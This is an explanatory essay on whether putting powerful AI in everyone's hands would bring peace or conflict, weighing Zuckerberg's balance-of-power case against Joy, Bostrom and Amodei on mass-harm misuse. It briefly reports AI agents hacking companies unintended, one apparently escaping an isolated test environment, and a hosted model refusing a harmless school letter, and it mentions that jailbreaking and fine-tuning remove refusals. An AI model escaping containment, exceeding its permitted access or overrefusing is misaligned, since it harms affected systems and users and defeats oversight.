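# Would powerful AI in everyone's hands bring peace or conflict? The arguments, the evidence and the limits of forecasting

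## What "AI in everyone's hands" means and what counts as conflict

People disagree about how peaceful a society would be if everyone in it could direct a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that people with such systems would keep one another in check. Dario Amodei, the head of rival developer Anthropic, has warned in an essay that the same tools would reach the few people who want to do great harm.

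Both men have in mind general-purpose systems, which can do tasks as different as drafting a contract and fixing a computer program. A *personal AI* is a capable system of this kind that acts on one person's instructions. *Wide distribution* means that most people can direct AI close to the best that exists, while *concentration* means that a few companies, governments or people control the best AI. Real arrangements fall between the two, and much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different arrangements.

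### Three forms of access

"Everyone has AI" could mean that everyone can use a company's model under the company's rules, run a model on their own machine, or put large numbers of AI systems to work. These arrangements differ in who can refuse a request, who can monitor use, and how equal people are.

Most users today have a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and takes requests through an app or a website. The company trains the model to refuse some requests and can add content filters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, points out that the company also controls every point of access. It can therefore monitor for misuse, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, ban a user, or withdraw the model. Hosted models sometimes refuse harmless requests too. Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective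 parents on the ground that standardised testing is unethical.

The company can usually monitor how people use the model as well. In August 2026, Meta's policies allowed it to train its systems on nearly every exchange people had with its assistant, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode that even Meta can't see into. In that mode, the model could still refuse requests as it was trained to, but the company would lose its most direct way of noticing that a customer was preparing a fraud.

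An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. They are enough for most purposes, but they don't show everything that went into making the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

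An open-weight model comes with the maker's refusals built in, but an owner can get around them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two ways to do this: fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the owner chooses, and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the safeguards miss it. The maker also cannot recall the model, and copies can run on private systems where nobody monitors them. The UK AI Security Institute therefore describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as persistent and irreversible. But a journalist with confidential files or a patient with an embarrassing question may want a model that nobody monitors.

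How equal this form of access makes people depends on the size of the model. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on the day of Zuckerberg's essay, has 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private uses such as document analysis and personal assistants. In Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta describes it as working on consumer hardware without a network connection.

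Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is also an open-weight model, and Amazon (2026) advertises the freedom to run it on one's own hardware. But Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. That is many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. At first it was unclear how easily even businesses could run Ergo, because Amazon had tuned it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Although anyone may download Ergo, in practice most individuals who use it will do so on somebody else's servers, and the owner of those servers can again refuse requests and monitor use.

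A person or firm can also direct many agents at once. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, and computing power, or compute, limits how many agents can run. Amazon reports that on the company's own software-engineering test, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task. At that price, a person with $100 can have about 70 such tasks done, while a firm with $1 million can have the same model do about 700,000.

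Zuckerberg acknowledges this inequality. He expects small numbers of people with agents to run companies "at significant scale", and Meta plans to offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra compute. He also relies on the inequality for safety, since he expects police forces and armies to have more compute than criminals and so to get more out of the same models. Equal access to a model therefore does not mean equal power, and an argument that requires equal power cannot rest on equal access. A customer who rents a large amount of compute is subject to the owner's terms, but an organisation that runs open weights on its own chips has no such supplier to refuse its requests or monitor its use.

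### Access in late 2026

AI already has many users, but they are spread unevenly. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December its assistant ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese brief relaying a Bloomberg report. That is about one person in seven worldwide, and about one user in twelve pays. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

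Open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, though estimates vary with the index and method used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this method, and Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, because the gap widens every day until the next release. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

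These averages hide large differences between tasks. Amazon measured Ergo at 74.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but at 20.5% and 72.6% on its own private set of very long tasks. Agents are meant for long unsupervised work, so people who depend on downloadable models may be further behind in the most powerful form of access than the usual estimate of a few months.

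Home computers lag further, though perhaps not by much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI from a year earlier or less (*Open-weight models*). If that still holds, models as capable as those the leading companies sell today will run on home computers by the end of 2027, and no one will be able to refuse or monitor their use.

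All these comparisons start from models that the public can use, but developers also have private ones. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's table includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system marked as unreleased. Developers also release some models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking ability only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing. Even Zuckerberg, who dislikes restriction, proposes that governments receive unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the finished ones. Access to good AI is very wide, but a small group is some distance ahead. Wide distribution in the strict sense, with most people able to direct something close to the best AI, does not yet exist.

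### Levels of conflict

"Conflict" is an even looser word than "access". Its mildest form is a dispute, such as a quarrel over a fence, a broken contract or a lawsuit, and a country with many lawsuits may simply be one whose people trust the courts. Crime includes fraud, theft and cyberattacks, which break into or sabotage someone's computer systems. Terrorism is violence, mostly against civilians, that a group or a lone person uses to try to frighten a wider public for a political end. Civil violence sets people within one country against each other or against their government, and ranges from riots to armed rebellion. War is organised fighting on a large scale. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project whose counts many researchers use, classifies fighting that involves at least one government, including civil wars as well as invasions, as an armed conflict once it has killed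 25 people in battle in a calendar year and as a war once it has killed 1,000.

AI could push these levels in opposite directions. If a personal AI can prepare a sound legal claim for a few dollars, more people will probably sue, including some who would otherwise have accepted the loss and some who would have assaulted the other party. Lawsuits would rise and assaults would fall, and whether that makes the society more peaceful depends on what one counts. Similarly, if AI makes every computer harder to break into and every victim easier to deceive, cyberattacks might fall while fraud rises, though both are crimes and the same people may commit both.

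Conflict at one level can also cause conflict at another. If a private group damages another country's power grid and that country blames a government, the crime could lead to war. Still, "will it bring peace or conflict?" is several questions, because AI could reduce contract disputes and also increase terrorism.

A low count of violent events can also reflect fear. A government that controls the only powerful AI might face very little open conflict because nobody dares to start any. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called the absence of violence "negative peace" and used "positive peace" for something closer to justice. This distinction is part of what divides the two camps. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people raise, and someone who ranks the risks that way may accept more disorder to avoid domination.

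Harm that people do with AI is also different from harm that AI does against its users' wishes. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, and count loss of control over AI as a malfunction. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, answered Zuckerberg's essay with examples of such malfunctions. In remarks printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, he pointed to AI models, including Meta's, that had hacked other companies when their developers had not meant them to. Such malfunctions are a serious problem, but they would be one even if everyone had good intentions. The dispute over personal AI and peace is about what happens when AI does what its users ask. It covers more than malicious use, since two honest neighbours with excellent AI lawyers can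 be in conflict for years without either of them misusing anything.

### The offence-defence balance

Whether giving everyone better tools makes people safer depends partly on whether the tools help attackers or defenders more. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack.

A bicycle thief buys a $20 pair of bolt cutters that can cut your lock, and you must spend $40 on a better lock to be as safe as before. You need two dollars for each of the thief's, so the balance favours offence. If a $5 fitting would have defeated the cutters, you would need only 25 cents for each of the thief's dollars, and the balance would favour defence.

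The relative costs of attack and defence change with the number of people involved. The same $20 cutters threaten every bicycle in town, and if a thousand owners each buy the $40 lock, they will have spent $40,000 to offset $20. Defence can also protect many people at once. A programmer who repairs a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair, however many attackers there are. AI therefore has no single offence-defence balance, and a result about one kind of attack or target may not apply to another.

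Timing matters as much as cost, because a defence that arrives a month after the means of attack can't help anyone attacked in between. In computer security, defenders get some time to prepare because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute regards this gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the better models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses before similarly skilled models become free to download, provided that they have enough staff and that the people who run the affected computers install the fixes.

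## The argument that AI for everyone keeps the peace

People who expect wide distribution of AI to keep the peace usually accept that it will equip some criminals too. They think everyone else will use the same tools to contain those criminals.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made an early version of this argument in December 2015, when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed them just after they announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes the interview at length. Musk said that they wanted many AIs, not a few, and hoped to tie each one to "an extension of individual human will". Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower him if he were Dr. Evil, the film villain. Altman replied that most humans are good, that their collective force contains the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI far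 more powerful than everything else would be more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Few people doubt that good users outnumber bad ones. People disagree mostly about whether that is enough to keep the peace, although Alexander himself worried that careless developers would build AIs that nobody could control.

OpenAI later stopped publishing its leading models, and Mark Zuckerberg took up the argument for wide distribution. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement of 30 July 2025, he promised everyone an AI beyond human ability that would help them pursue their own goals. His reasons were freedom and prosperity. On safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later he argued that wide distribution was itself the source of safety. He outlined this new position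 in an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarises, and set it out fully in the essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026. His argument relies on a *balance of power*, a condition in which no party is strong enough to dominate the others. Meta would gain if people accepted this argument, since it has long favoured open models and has struggled to keep up with rivals that do not, as Fortune (2026) reported.

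Zuckerberg's argument relies on people checking one another and on defenders being stronger than attackers. Other writers argue that AI agents could also help keep the peace by making agreements much easier to reach.

### Mutual checking

Zuckerberg argues that no single AI could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and the AI would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He would rather have many AI agents, each loyal to its own user, that compete and restrain one another as people do in a market.

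Suppose a landlord with 200 flats routinely keeps deposits that he should return. Today each tenant faces the landlord's lawyer alone, and most give up. If every tenant had an AI agent that could read the lease, find the other tenants and draft a joint complaint, the landlord would expect a challenge and might start returning the money. This would work because the tenants could discover what he did and penalize him for it, and because he would want to avoid the penalty.

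Those conditions often hold for a company or a government office, which has an address and something to lose, but less often for a violent attacker. An attacker who hides behind stolen accounts may not expect anyone to find him, and one who expects to die in the attack may not care whether anyone does.

Zuckerberg compares the balance of power he envisions to the one between democratic institutions. But a legislature and a court check each other under rules about who may block whom, and both normally accept the result. Giving everyone AI doesn't create such rules. Yank-Jacobs (2026) objects in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that good, evil and ambivalent people would all receive the same powers.

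A balance of power can also be violent. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, uses the television series *House of the Dragon* as an example. One ruling house has a near-monopoly on dragons and enforces a brutal peace. When the house splits and both sides keep their dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war. The example illustrates a gap in the argument, though a fantasy series isn't evidence about AI. Equal power makes domination harder, but people may still fight if each side thinks it can win. Zuckerberg could fairly answer that peace under a monopoly is only negative peace, in Galtung's sense, and that people should want more. He would then be defending freedom, and would still need a separate argument that this kind of freedom will be peaceful.

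Zuckerberg also concedes that the balance could collapse. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If a lab with 2% of the world's compute managed this, it would have about twice as much effective computing power as the rest of the world. He hopes that several labs would reach this point at around the same time. If one got there well ahead of the others, ordinary people's agents could do little to restrain it.

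### Stronger defence

Altman expected the defenders to win because there are more of them. Zuckerberg adds that police forces and armies will have more compute than criminals, and in some cases better models. His point is hard to combine with mutual checking, because citizens who are much weaker than the police can't easily restrain them. Both ideas can hold only if the state is stronger than any gang but weaker than the public as a whole. In theory, a police force could have a thousand times the compute of the largest gang, while the public together had a thousand times the compute of the police. But the public's combined compute could restrain the police only if millions of people can act together, and owning a good AI doesn't by itself organise them.

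The argument from defence is strongest in computer security. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. He stresses the many small organisations that are poorly protected today. A rural clinic cannot hire a security team, but it could ask an AI to check its network every night. He also cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident in the summer of 2026. The incident is also evidence for his critics, because the attacker, according to Platformer, was an OpenAI agent that should have been in an isolated test environment.

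Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the government harden critical infrastructure in the near term. He is fully confident of better security only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, the clinic is safer only if it installs the repairs before someone attacks it.

In his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means deliberately speeding up technologies that help defenders. He wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines to protect against disease, and software with mathematically provable security to protect against hacking. He prefers defences that need no central authority, because whoever runs a central defence can turn it against the people it protects.

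Buterin's proposal is about which technologies to build, so it supports giving everyone air filters more directly than giving everyone general-purpose AI, which also helps attackers. Although he favours decentralised defence, he suggested in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two, if liability rules proved too weak and society needed time to prepare.

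Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that restriction would work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already so widespread that only drastic controls could stop them from spreading. Such controls would leave society dependent on a few companies, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. They add that a request often doesn't reveal the user's purpose, since a marketer and a fraudster might both ask a model for a persuasive email. They would put more of the defence where the harm arrives, for example in the filter that screens the victim's email, and they would build resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and recover. This approach also works against stolen and foreign models, which a domestic restriction may not reach, but it helps least when recovery is impossible.

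One of Newton's objections is that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Zuckerberg does discuss biological and chemical weapons, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. He says he would change his strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Newton is right that waiting for examples is not good enough if the first one kills millions of people. The past record is also of limited reassurance if serious harm was rare partly because few people had the skill to cause it.

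Zuckerberg has a better answer elsewhere in the essay. He proposes approving new treatments faster and controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. Material controls can stop an attack before it starts, and Buterin's clean air would limit the spread of a disease that nobody had yet identified. But somebody has to build and pay for these defences in advance, and without them a population with excellent personal AI would still be exposed.

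### Cheaper agreement

Many conflicts arise without anyone acting maliciously. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people with incompatible wishes would often settle matters themselves if bargaining were easy enough.

Suppose Ana plays the drums at night and keeps Ben, her neighbour, awake. Playing is worth $30 a week to her, and quiet is worth $50 to him. If the law gives Ben a right to quiet, Ana stops, because she would pay at most $30 for permission and he wouldn't accept less than $50. If the law gives Ana a right to play, Ben can pay her $40 to stop, which leaves each of them $10 better off. The drumming stops either way, and the law determines whether Ben pays. The sums between $30 and $50 form the *bargaining range*, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

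*Transaction costs* are the time, money and effort needed to find, negotiate and enforce an agreement. Ana and Ben's deal gains them a total of $20 a week. If arranging and policing it took $25 worth of effort a week, they wouldn't bother, and Ben would lie awake getting angrier. If AI agents could do the same work for $1, Ana and Ben would make the deal.

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends this idea to whole cities. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that a parent's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street because the child has asthma. A truck's agent either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once. The agents of 10,000 residents could also instantly join together to set a single price for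 accepting a factory's extra pollution. This would provide some of the organisation that mutual checking needs, because members of a large public cannot effectively oppose a company if they cannot find one another.

Someone can still hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a new development privately tell their AI agents the least they would accept, and that the software combine these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. An owner who exaggerates risks losing the deal and gains nothing if it goes through. Krier also suggests taxing claimed values, so that someone who claims a house is worth $10 million in order to block a project has to pay tax on that amount.

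These schemes put a price on harm, which gives richer people an advantage. If Ben had only $20 a week to spare, he could not buy quiet from Ana however badly he slept. Krier acknowledges the problem with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. Krier leaves it to the law and democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights. People may also resent the procedure. One reader replied that "much of this world is possible today", and that humans hate it. An offer of $40 can settle a quarrel between neighbours, but it can also insult someone who thinks that quiet at night is not for sale.

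Krier concedes that AI agents can do little to stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, because such a person isn't looking for a deal. He leaves that job to the state, which must also run the courts that make a trucking company pay what its agent promised. But a state can break its own promises. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it later. Faster negotiation alone would not solve it, but Krier hopes that public records of every bargain would make breaking promises politically damaging for the state. Political scientists find the same problem behind some wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

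Making bargaining easier can also lead to too much of it. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut the cost of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. An agent doesn't run short of time as a person does, so it can conduct many negotiations at once and continue them for months. But the paper also warns of congestion. When tailoring a job application with AI takes almost no effort, each applicant has a reason to send more of them, and employers then struggle to pick out the right candidate. The market works worse even though each applicant has acted sensibly.

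Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation of this effect, in which customers' agents sent requests to service providers. When every customer had an agent, the number of requests rose fivefold and the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, so the total number of replies fell by about 80%. Net welfare, the benefit from successful matches after costs, fell by 88%. Adding prices to the simulation recovered most of the loss.

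The simulated customers wanted contractors and had no quarrel with anyone, so the percentages are weak evidence about disputes. The mechanism could still apply to disputes, because a mediator or a housing officer can also read only so many complaints. Charging a fee for each complaint would reduce the number of complaints, but it would also deter some poor people with good cases, who would lose part of what they had gained from personal AI.

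### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg uses lawyers as an example. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would deliver justice more fairly and efficiently than they do now, when the two sides often differ in skill and money.

The claim about fairness is plausible. If the lawyers are equally good, the facts and the law should decide more cases. The claim about efficiency is more doubtful, because cheap lawyers change which cases people bring and which they settle.

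Suppose a tenant claims $2,000 from a landlord. The tenant's lawyer puts the chance of winning at 60%, so going to court is worth $1,200 on average before costs. The landlord's lawyer puts the tenant's chance at 50%, so the landlord expects to lose $1,000 before costs. If a trial costs each side $1,500, the tenant has no reason to sue, and the landlord can ignore the claim. If it costs each side $500, the tenant will accept anything above $700 and the landlord will pay up to $1,500, so they'll probably settle. If AI cuts the cost to $20 each, the tenant will want at least $1,180 and the landlord will pay at most $1,020, so they can't agree on a settlement and they go to court.

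So cheaper lawyers can increase both the number of claims and the share that go to trial. Better lawyers could have the opposite effect if they brought the two sides' predictions closer together. If a trial costs the tenant and the landlord $20 each, they have room to settle when their estimates of the tenant's chances differ by less than two percentage points, because that gap is worth less than the $40 they would save. The number of trials depends on whether AI improves legal prediction fast enough to offset the fall in costs. Zuckerberg offers no evidence on this, and a court with human judges could be overwhelmed even if its verdicts improved.

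Extending the argument from lawsuits to violence is harder still. In court, a judge decides who is right, the parties are known, and each side can answer before anything happens to it. An appeal or a payment can correct many of the mistakes. Two neighbours with equally good lawyers can therefore expect a decision on the merits. In a gunfight, the result may depend on who shoots first, even if their guns are equally good.

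For the thought experiment to carry over, victims or the police would need to be able to identify attackers, and the attackers would need to fear the consequences. Defences would have to work in time, or the damage would have to be repairable. The state would also have to be strong enough to punish attackers and honest enough not to abuse that strength. These conditions often hold for a local burglar with a job and a family. Fewer hold for a fraudster in a country that won't cooperate, and none may hold for someone spreading an engineered disease.

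### Control over the agents

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's goal but thinks the plan would not achieve it. In a response quoted in a round-up by Jim Shimabukuro, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among the users of a system from a balance of power over the system itself. He argues that if everyone's agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, people have access to the system but Meta still controls it. "This is home ownership in a company town," he writes. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also supports the goal but expresses distrust of Zuckerberg.

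Goertzel's objection weakens some parts of the argument more than others. Ana and Ben could still settle their dispute through agents that Meta hosts. But citizens who wanted to restrain Meta, or to restrain a government that could give Meta orders, would be relying on computers their opponent controls.

The best reply is that people can leave. Krier expects users to abandon agents that don't serve them, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, with the essay, and Axios reported that it planned to open a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 afterwards. But open weights give independence only to people who have somewhere to run them. Yank-Jacobs notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute. Tech Policy Press complains that Zuckerberg doesn't talk about this source of power,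 but he does say he wants Meta and the other owners to devote most of their compute to people's own goals, though the owners would still decide whether to keep that commitment.

Zuckerberg thinks AI companies have good reasons to behave well. In a post of 15 September 2026, quoted in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026), he wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that AI companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. Customer demand protects the customer but not anyone the customer wants to cheat, because a fraudster also wants an agent that does what he asks. Liability could protect victims if they could trace the harm to a company, but that will be difficult when the fraudster has altered a downloaded model.

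Even independent agents may be unequal. A commenter on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website worried that people with more powerful agents could trick the payment system and that agents might differ in intelligence much more than humans do. Krier's essay contains a partial answer. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he suggests that governments fund basic agents for poor people, as they fund public defenders.

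The comparison with phones fails if an agent performs better the more compute its owner buys. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that the price of an agent could then rise with the stakes, although they expect the benefit of extra compute to diminish eventually. How soon it diminishes probably depends on the task. A dispute over a tenancy deposit has a limited number of good arguments, so a cheap agent may find all of them. A large computer system may have thousands of undiscovered flaws, and whoever can pay for a longer search may keep finding more.

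## The argument that AI for everyone spreads the means of violence

When Steven Levy asked about Dr. Evil, Sam Altman replied that good people would contain him because there are so many more of them. But wide distribution could lead to violence in two ways that their numbers wouldn't prevent. A few people who want to do great harm could kill a million people before anyone reacts. Good people could also come to fear one another enough to strike first, even in a society where nobody wants to do great harm.

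### The few who want mass harm

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described the first route in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He compared twentieth-century weapons with what genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual molecules) might make possible. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes were usually large. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

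Self-replication worried Joy most. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism can multiply after its release, so the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker can afford. Joy had personal reasons to think about lone attackers, because Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had badly injured a friend of his during a 17-year bombing campaign that killed three people. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

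Joy thought the breakthrough needed for molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything cheaply, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020. Later writers still kept his distinction between weapons that need rare materials and weapons that need mainly knowledge. That distinction matters for AI because AI supplies knowledge.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turns this worry into a general hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

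Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students would have tried to guess why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of this scenario, attackers destroy many cities.

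These attackers come from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of punishment doesn't deter them. A peaceful majority with the same weapons could retaliate after an attack on a city but couldn't prevent it.

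Whether wide distribution of AI would be catastrophic depends on how much damage one successful attack could do, not just on whether AI makes attacks easier. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

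Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of would-be attackers might lower the risk only slightly, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose a programme cuts the number from 8,000 to 4,000. If one attacker is enough, or even if it takes 1,000, the programme doesn't prevent the disaster. It makes a difference only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number of attackers would reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard on AI models that stops half of the people who try to misuse them.

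Scott Alexander used a similar thought experiment against OpenAI in 2015. In his parable, the leading thinkers of the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. Their physicists discover a bomb that needs no uranium, only parts from a Model T engine, but a small mistake in building it would blow up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both halves of the planet are gone.

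People in the parable die because somebody was clumsy, which fits Alexander's concern about careless developers better than a worry about terrorists. But the parable and "easy nukes" have the same logic: if a single failure can cause a disaster that nobody can repair, safety depends on the worst or clumsiest person who has the technology, much more than on everyone else's good intentions. Neither story is evidence that AI is such a technology. Alexander had separate reasons for thinking it might be, mostly about how quickly AI could outgrow human control.

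### Skill and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei applies the argument to people who misuse AI that works as intended. He quotes Joy and observes that mass killing requires both motive and ability. He thinks few people have both. Someone able to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these.

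There are exceptions. Amodei mentions Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, which Amodei says is because even they weren't able to.

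His central claim is that AI could supply the missing ability. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 10,000 with the skill to cause an epidemic and 100 who want to cause one. If the two traits are unrelated, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone has both. If skilled people are less likely than others to want to cause an epidemic, the chance is lower still. But if everyone had an AI that provided the skill on request, all 100 people who want to cause an epidemic would be able to.

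Amodei rejects the objection that the information was already on the internet. He says that some of it never was, and that information was only part of the difficulty. He compares AI to technical support, which helps someone who doesn't understand computers find out what went wrong and try again. An AI might give similar help through a process lasting weeks or months. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI's help than without it. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success.

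Amodei worries most about biology because a disease spreads by itself, while organising detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations is slow. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which are much less likely to kill people and which defenders might keep up with if they invest enough. Zuckerberg's best examples come from software and Amodei's from disease, so they disagree less about any particular kind of attack than their conclusions suggest.

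Amodei welcomes the idea of giving everyone a genius-level AI, provided it refuses to help with weapons of mass destruction. Because users can get around any model's refusals, Anthropic also runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. On some models, the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei fears that competitors will drop theirs to save money, and he expects governments will eventually have to act.

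This approach allows very wide access to hosted models. It doesn't work for an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and competes with free ones, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Meta has in the opposite one.

### Whether the motive exists

Amodei says the best objection to his own case is that many of the people who would gain most from AI's help are disturbed and may not want help with a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that attract many violent men. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed attackers may not have the patience.

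Amodei thinks this is flimsy protection. Motives can change, and ideological terrorists are often patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. People have already used language models in attacks, though not biological ones. Even a very rare motive, he writes, "only has to materialize once". That overstates the point a little, since the attacker must also succeed. His forecast is more moderate: he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one when millions of people have the ability for a few years.

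The argument about patience may also weaken as AI improves. An AI agent that works unattended for weeks could take over much of the planning and tedious checking that a disturbed person would abandon. The person would still have to do the physical work or find someone else to do it.

Past attacks, whose rarity reassures Zuckerberg, could have been rare because few people wanted to carry them out or because few were able to. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Neither group was after money, so the lack of a financial motive doesn't explain why they didn't do worse. Lack of ability therefore seems to have been a real obstacle for organised groups. Much less is known about loners, most of whom never got far enough for anyone to learn what they wanted. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg himself asks for extra humility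 about this risk because there are so few precedents.

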